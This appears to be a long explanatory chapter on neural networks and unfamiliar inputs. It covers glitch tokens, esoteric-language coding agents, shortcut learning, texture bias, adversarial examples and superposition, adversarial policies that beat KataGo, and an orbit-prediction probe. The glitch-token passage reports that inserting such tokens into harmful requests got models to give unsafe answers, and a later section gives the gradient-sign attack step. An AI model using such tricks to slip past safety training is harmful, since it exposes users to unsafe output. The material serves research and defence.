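Land and Bartolo wanted to find glitch tokens without prompting a model with its whole vocabulary. In most models, they look for unusually short embeddings, since weight decay shrinks the ones that training never updates. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors for input and output, so the steps that lower a token's logit also change its embedding. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference vector r, and compute for each token

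1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

This is close to zero if uᵢ points in the same direction as r, which suggests that token i was hardly trained either. They then test the 2% of tokens with the lowest values, using prompts that would make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% for every prompt.

The method works well on OLMo, where it can be checked because the training data are public. The measurements from OLMo's weights closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. When Land and Bartolo tested almost all of OLMo's vocabulary, 191 tokens met their criterion, and 175 of these were in the most suspicious 2%. They found glitch tokens in every open model they examined, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

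Later models have glitch tokens too. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, whose vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to the *gpt-oss* documentation. Finke (2025) used these weights in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* to find strings that GPT-5 misreads. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it gave a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The reply was in the wrong language but close in meaning, so GPT-5 must have had some training on the token.

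The troublesome tokens that Finke found had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would have missed them. He could not fully explain their length. He also asked several models to translate 50 Chinese tokens of this kind and name their language. The OpenAI models failed on many of them, while Anthropic's Claude 4 got them all right, presumably because its vocabulary splits the same strings differently.

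*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repairs glitch tokens by changing how the text is split. For each glitch token, the method searches for sequences of ordinary tokens that spell the same string, tests them, and stores the one the model handles best in a table. Whenever a glitch token appears in a prompt, a program swaps in its replacement. The model's weights and the ordinary tokens don't change. Across ten open models, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens, compared with 71% for the best of three methods that alter the model's weights or internal computation.

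Tang and colleagues count between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo do. Tang's group uses a much broader definition, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the problem has grown. They count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and a model can use a token correctly even if it can't count its letters.

Still, some of these failures have practical consequences. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a single glitch token that belongs to a library of icons. The model described it as a game about building forts, but gave the right answer when they put a space in the middle. They also inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it.

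### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

The success of this repair is surprising in one respect, because the replacement sequences are themselves unusual. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally splits a string in only one way. The word "download" could also be split into "down" and "load", or into eight separate letters, but these splits would hardly ever have appeared in training. By a strict definition, these inputs are far outside the training distribution, although a person reading the text would see no difference.

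Models often cope with text that has been split into tokens in unusual ways. Tang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Brian Siyuan Zheng and others as evidence of this, and their own experiments support it. Simply breaking glitch tokens into single characters or bytes, without looking for the best split, fixed about half of them in the three models they tried.

Unusual splits can also cause errors. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues deleted the merging rules that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer could no longer form them. But some ordinary tokens depend on the same rules. "Infrastructure" became three tokens instead of one, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, then failed a test on the word that it had passed before. Over the whole vocabulary, Qwen failed on 6.5% of the tokens it had previously handled correctly, and a version of Meta's Llama failed on 9.7% of its own.

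Models probably tolerate such text because its pieces are common tokens with well-trained embeddings. They also get plenty of practice at combining pieces into words, since rare words, names and misspellings are all split into pieces. A glitch token is a single piece, so the model has no common pieces to combine.

### Programming in obscure languages

A programming language can be unfamiliar even if every character in it is common. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested models on five languages that people invented mainly as jokes or puzzles:

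- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them.
- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can run through them in different directions.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds every program by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are written as the dialogue of a play.

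On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, 684,596 projects carry the tag for Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

The test has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to standard algorithms for searching and counting. A program must pass six checks to count as a solution. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and tried several ways of prompting, some of which let the model revise its program up to five times in response to errors. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any obscure language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

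These scores suggest that the models' programming ability hardly extends beyond familiar languages. But a few months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to models working as agents. The agents could keep files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. In the other four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, including 100% in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, scored 11.3%.

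In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique known as *metaprogramming*, instead of writing the obscure language directly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every check. When the researchers forbade this technique, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language.

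Telling weaker agents about the technique hardly helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also received a small library of Python code for generating Brainfuck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 with the library, up from 4. Sonnet apparently understood the idea but lacked the code to carry it out, while Haiku could not use the library well.

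Rarity probably isn't what makes these languages hard, either. Sharma and Chopra argued that the kind of error depends on how scarce a language is, because programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 often ran but gave wrong answers, whereas most programs in the other three languages were not valid. But by their own count, GitHub has more projects for Whitespace, one of those three, than for Befunge-98 (125 versus 86). As an agent, Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and only 5% in Brainfuck, which has about 16 times as many projects. In Brainfuck, the programmer has to keep track of positions on the tape, which people also find difficult, and one slip can ruin everything that follows.

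Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the strongest models' training data, so they do not claim the test is strictly out of distribution. The tested models also date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones. The first set of low scores was already a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 could do with better tools.

### Why some strange inputs are easy

How well a network handles unfamiliar input seems to depend mostly on whether something can turn that input into a form the network has learned to handle, without changing the original problem. Splitting a glitch token into ordinary tokens does this, and so does writing Python that generates Brainfuck. The sine network in the first section that received sin x and cos x as inputs extrapolated well for a similar reason.

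People can't easily tell how a model will handle a text by looking at it. They see letters, but the network receives embeddings, so "fortawesome" and "fort awesome" look almost the same to a person and are very different inputs to a model. A page of code in the programming language Whitespace looks blank to a person, but a capable agent can run it, read the error messages and correct it.

A model can behave oddly even when all the tokens in a prompt are common, so checking the tokens is not enough either. In July 2026, users found that a message containing little more than "see the below" and a dash could make Claude Opus 5 write what looked like a user's message instead of a reply. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, suggests that the model was continuing the prompt as an unfinished text, as a model does before finetuning. One reader got this result about 70% of the time, while another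 failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through its API.

Tang and colleagues cite this as a glitch token, but the reports contain no evidence of a token that lacked training. More likely, messages that announce a text and then leave it out were rare in Claude's finetuning data. Engineers can check every token in a vocabulary, since even the largest have only a few hundred thousand, but there are too many combinations to check because the number of possible prompts multiplies with each added token.

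## Why do image classifiers that match people on ordinary photographs differ on unusual ones?

An image classifier receives roughly what a person sees, a grid of coloured points, so researchers can show the same picture to a network and a person and compare their answers. On ordinary photographs, good networks and people mostly agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that they recognize objects in the same way, because an ordinary photograph contains many clues to the same answer, and the network and the person may rely on different ones.

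### Learning whatever predicts the label

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer matched shape. It had learned the positions of the stars and moons rather than their shapes. A person would probably have used shape, but a rule based on position fits the training pictures equally well, as does one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

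Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a *shortcut*. It works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The training loss does not penalize a shortcut, even when the intended rule seems obvious to people.

Real photographs contain plenty of shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, and some classifiers that recognized them there failed when the cow was on a beach. A network can label green hills with no animals "herd of grazing sheep". Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had much more of it than others.

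Animals also take shortcuts. In one experiment, researchers found that rats were using the smell of the paint to distinguish colours that their eyes can barely register. People also recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings, but they lose much less accuracy than networks when those surroundings are missing.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, since most of the added cow photographs will also show cows on grass. Changing the network's architecture sometimes removes one. For example, a convolutional network can't use the position shortcut in the star and moon task, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

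### Texture and shape

The best-known comparison between people and networks uses pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one image in the style of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

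Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Training on ImageNet does little to make a network use overall shape. A version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. On these pictures, the patch version's score fell to 10.0%. When an ordinary ResNet-50 was trained on them, its answers matched shape rather than texture 81% of the time, and it was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, although not blur. Since the architecture was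 the same, the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

Later work found problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture in the combined pictures fills the background as well as the object, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network recognizes. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

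The pictures are also hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet categories, the networks identified the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. People often disagreed about the textures; their agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a new set of clearer pictures, each showing either a shape or a texture, the networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

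Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one kind of clue at a time. They tested twenty people and twelve networks and measured how much of their normal accuracy each kept. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter weakens texture. The table gives some of the results as percentages of normal accuracy. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

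| Viewer | Overall shape broken up | Small shapes broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost most of it without small shapes. Burgert's group concludes that these networks depend on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The test has weaknesses, because the filter leaves some texture behind and cutting up a picture adds edges. But both experiments suggest that older networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape. Better training removed much of this difference in ResNet-50 without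 changing its architecture.

Which clues are useful also depends on the type of image. In the same study, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A human-like preference for shape might make networks worse at those tasks.

### Changes that people cannot see

Adversarial examples, the deliberately altered inputs mentioned earlier, often look unchanged to a person. To make one, an attacker usually runs training in reverse, leaving the weights alone and changing the image x to raise the loss. One standard method repeats the step

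x ← x + α · sign(∇L)

where ∇L shows how the loss responds to each pixel value and α is a small step size. After every step, the program pulls back any value that has moved more than a set limit from the original. A typical limit is 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal digital image.

Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by 1 would move a logit up or down by 0.001. Changing all of them by 2/255 in random directions moves the logit by only about 0.003, because most of the effects cancel out. If every change goes in the direction that raises the logit, the total is about 1.2. This is why random noise of the same strength is usually harmless, and why attackers need the gradient or something like it to choose those directions. Attackers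 have also beaten strong Go programs by searching for their weak points.

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why a network should be sensitive to those particular patterns. For years, many researchers thought of the patterns as accidents, caused by too little data or by the odd geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and supported the argument with a strange experiment:

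1. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

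When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, a network trained on the altered pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% after training on the altered pictures and 96.6% after normal training. This is surprising because the new training set looks mislabelled to a person, so one would expect the network to learn nothing useful from it.

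In a second version, the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". The visible dog therefore predicted the label "cat", and a network that relied on it would get ordinary dogs wrong. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It must have learned features from the faint alterations that also occur in untouched photographs and go with the right class there, so these features are real even though people can't see them.

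Ilyas and colleagues define the idea for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is a number computed from the image, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

is also above zero, where δ is any change that the attacker may make. A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so to the loss a faint pattern of pixels is as good a clue as a tail or a pair of ears.

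The same work explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up the same faint clues. In a test of five architectures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

However, not every adversarial example contains useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks, and that a new network can't learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the mislabelled-picture result and calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

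### Too many features for the space

A newer explanation concerns how networks represent features. While processing an image, a network computes lists of numbers called *activations*. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of these numbers. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent far more features if the directions are only nearly at right angles. This is called *superposition*, and it works as long as only a few features are active at once.

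Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an ordinary photograph fully activates two of them, the unwanted part is 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. But an attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of only 0.2 gets 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as if feature j itself were fully present.

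Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed more features together were generally easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs, a defence known as *adversarial training*, made them pack in fewer features.

Nobody can directly measure or control superposition in a full-size classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. A second network was used to break ResNet-18's activations into separate features. In ResNet-18's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images from a strong attack activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by slightly activating many unrelated features.

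In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted adversarial attacks from the overlaps between features. In a simple artificial task with as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the predicted directions. Attacks made for one network worked on another 5% of the time if the two networks' features were arranged differently, and 98% of the time if the training data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

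In classifiers of real photographs, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the researchers represented ten classes in two dimensions. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

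Gorton and Lewis think the alterations in the mislabelled-picture experiment are combinations of many ordinary, useful features, each faintly activated, and that the new network learns from those. If so, the photographs need not contain a separate set of brittle patterns. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. In small networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. But the attacks were several times larger than any weak feature, so the networks could hardly have kept the weak features, and it isn't clear that the features of real photographs divide so neatly into strong and weak.

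### Images that match only inside a network

Adversarial examples look the same to a person and different to a network. Researchers can also search for images that look different to a person and the same to a network. Two lights with different mixes of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye, and vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer. The activations in later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label.

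A network's metamers are images that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activity in one of the network's layers. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, such as a change of lighting, people should recognize its metamers. People did recognize metamers made from early layers. For those made from the last layers, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The results were the same for five standard networks, five more trained on larger datasets, and networks trained without labels. Networks that recognize spoken words produced the same result with sounds.

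Other networks mostly couldn't recognize these images either. The better they did on one network's metamers, the better people tended to do. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. So the metamers aren't evidence that all networks share a way of seeing that people lack. The faint clues in the mislabelled pictures were less specific to one network, since other architectures could learn from them.

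Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers more recognizable to people, but in every network they remained much harder to recognize than natural images. Networks that better resisted adversarial examples didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

### Are people and networks taking the same test?

Some researchers think such results exaggerate the difference. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people odd images that networks had confidently labelled and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose. Earlier work had called some of these images totally unrecognizable to human eyes. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label more often than the alternatives.

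The 2020 reply *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across people and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from simple cues such as colour, and the short list of possible answers helped them. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. People can apparently guess some of a network's labels, but this doesn't show that they see what the network responds to.

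People also seem to be slightly affected by subtle changes to images. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither picture showed a cat, but people chose the one altered to push a network towards answering "cat" slightly more often than chance. The effect is far weaker than in networks, where a similar change can reverse the answer.

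Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that fair comparisons must separate *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. A network receives every pixel value exactly, but human eyes can't register a change of two brightness levels, so a person who isn't fooled by such a change may not have seen it. An ordinary classifier also has to divide its probability among a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that a picture is noise that looks a bit like a cheetah. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has made a related argument that people are biased in how they judge machines.

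Experimenters can remove some of these differences. In the texture experiments, a burst of noise followed each picture to limit further processing in the human brain, because the networks had only a single pass. Burgert and colleagues replaced the silhouette icons with written names and gave people a "not clear" button.

The distinction also matters when a network does well, because a high score can overstate what it has learned. The rats performed well on a colour test without much colour vision, and the X-ray network scored well without learning much about pneumonia. The distinction doesn't explain away the metamers, because different buttons or a longer look would hardly help anyone find a dog in what looks like noise.

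### How far newer models have closed the gap

CLIP's scores in the table above are close to human scores, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions may be the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this explanation with a more direct comparison, in which adding language to the training of image networks shifted their answers markedly from texture towards shape. But it measures the shift with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, so some of the objections to the original test may apply.

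Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fall between older classifiers and people in how often they choose shape over texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested many of these models with multiple-choice questions about the original 2018 pictures. The models chose shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. People could presumably name the texture too if asked, so the human figure may partly reflect how they understand the question.

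It is less clear whether the language part of these models makes them favour shape. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven of the models with the image networks inside them. Only four differed significantly from their image networks, two towards shape and two towards texture. The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

Another approach is to train networks on human judgements of similarity, such as which of three objects is the odd one out. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement with such judgements depends more on how a network learns than on its size. In 2025 they reported that finetuning image models on a large set of simulated human judgements made the models' judgements more human-like and improved their accuracy on some unfamiliar images. A network can match people's similarity judgements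 and still be open to attacks on individual pixels, because judgements about ordinary photographs provide little information about how it should respond to changes that nobody can see.

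## Can a network perform at expert level without learning what an expert knows?

Image classifiers can match people on ordinary photographs while relying on different clues. The difference can matter even when a network surpasses every human expert, which is surprising because a shortcut seems unlikely to take it that far. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any professional but still loses to a strategy that beginners can stop. Another network predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly, yet it failed to learn the force that produces them, even when researchers gave it examples of it.

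### Learning Go by self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups are safe.

KataGo's network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses both to search possible continuations, and the number of *visits* per move measures how far the search goes. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

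KataGo learned by *self-play*, playing an enormous number of games against itself. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves its search had preferred, and its estimates closer to the games' actual results.

In self-play, the network produces its own training distribution, which contains only the positions that two copies of it tend to reach. Suppose the network wrongly rates some kind of group of stones as safe. Training would correct the error if the opponent attacked such groups and won. But the opponent is the same network, so it also rates them as safe and rarely attacks. In theory, an idealized form of self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

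In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such errors by training a second program to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, this attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The attacker began with random weights, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

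The first successful attack seemed to exploit a technicality in the scoring rules. Under the rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones can't avoid capture. The attacking program left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them. The attacking program then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games this way. The researchers blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while more moves could still change the result, then trained a new attacking program against the patched version.

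### A ring of stones

The new program beat KataGo by capturing large groups that form a ring, so its strategy became known as the *cyclic attack*. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

In a typical game analyzed by an expert player on the team, the attacking program opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacking program started a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually formed a ring. From move 74 onwards, the attacking program slowly built a second wall outside the ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved its stones with simple moves that even a player with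 only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which decided the game.

In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for nearly the whole game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The researchers also gave it a billion visits on each of five positions from lost games in which it still had a winning move. It chose a losing move every time. Search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it probably reveals the danger only when it reaches the capture itself. The attacking program also set its traps earlier when KataGo searched more, on average about eight moves before the capture instead of six.

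Yet the attacking program is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The public also played it on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, Pelrine beat the strongest program then available on the server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other leading programs, so the weakness isn't specific to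 one set of weights.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about one in 1,250 of its self-play games from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacking program in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

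Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives the share of games each program lost to a cyclic attack after the attacking program had trained against it.

| Program under attack | Attack wins at 4,096 visits | Attack wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% | not reported |
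| KataGo in December 2023, hand-built positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more hand-built positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 59% | 42% |
| New program based on a vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

After training on hand-built positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacking program, but it lost to retrained ones. Tseng's group found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacking program could get KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, and fewer when KataGo searched more. The developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 version still lost to another cyclic attack.

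The second defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness. The researchers alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacking program and training that program against the new KataGo. Each time, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the program it had just trained on, given a moderate amount of search, but further training let the attacking program win again with a slightly different ring. The researchers also trained a separate attacking program that had never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

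The third defence tested a possible cause. As far as anyone knows, all the programs that lost to cyclic attacks were convolutional networks. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network, with its small filters, learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. For example, the rule might pass a count of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone, which would work along a simple chain but could count the same points twice on a ring.

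Tseng's group trained a Go program from scratch on a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can directly affect every other. It won two of three games against professionals. The original attacking program, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but a retrained version won 78% even at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause, though the researchers allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause, but their results are also consistent with a more general weakness of deep learning. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues report that it resists cyclic positions better but remains vulnerable.

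A reader commenting on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo nearly has the right concept, with a bug or two that more training could fix, or whether its errors go on without end. Later results fit neither description well. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng's group found use a ring, so the errors are not random. But the rings differ in size, position and contents, and learning to defend one kind did not protect KataGo from the next. Although they all look like the same trick to a person, KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring instead of a general way to tell whether a ring is safe.

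The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024. Later versions may be harder to beat, but nobody appears to have published a test showing that the weakness is gone.

### A network that predicts orbits

A Go program fails visibly when it loses a game. The orbit network didn't fail visibly on its training task, so the researchers needed a different kind of test.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues based their experiment on the step from Kepler to Newton. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same laws of motion explained many things that Kepler's ellipses could not. The researchers asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

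A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Each system was written as a long sequence of positions, with every coordinate divided into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. Each bin had its own token, and the transformer was trained to predict the next token, as a language model is. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its average squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position.

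### How the inductive bias probe works

Since several rules may predict the same orbits, Vafa's group looked at how the network learns something new from very few examples, when it has to fall back on its inductive bias. If the network has organized orbits by Newton's quantities, that bias should favour rules that use those quantities. The test, called an *inductive bias probe*, has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate description of the world that assigns each input x a *state*, written φ(x). In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the arrangement of the pieces. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
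2. Invent a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state. For a board game, toss a coin for each board to label it 0 or 1, and give that label to every list of moves that leads to the board.
3. Finetune a copy of the network on this dataset, and record its outputs for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented datasets. Vafa's group used 100, with 100 examples in each.
5. Compare the outputs for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

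No output for a new board is right or wrong, since the labels come from coin tosses. The probe measures consistency instead. Write m for a finetuned copy, and P for the proportion of pairs, averaged over the datasets. The two scores are

R = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

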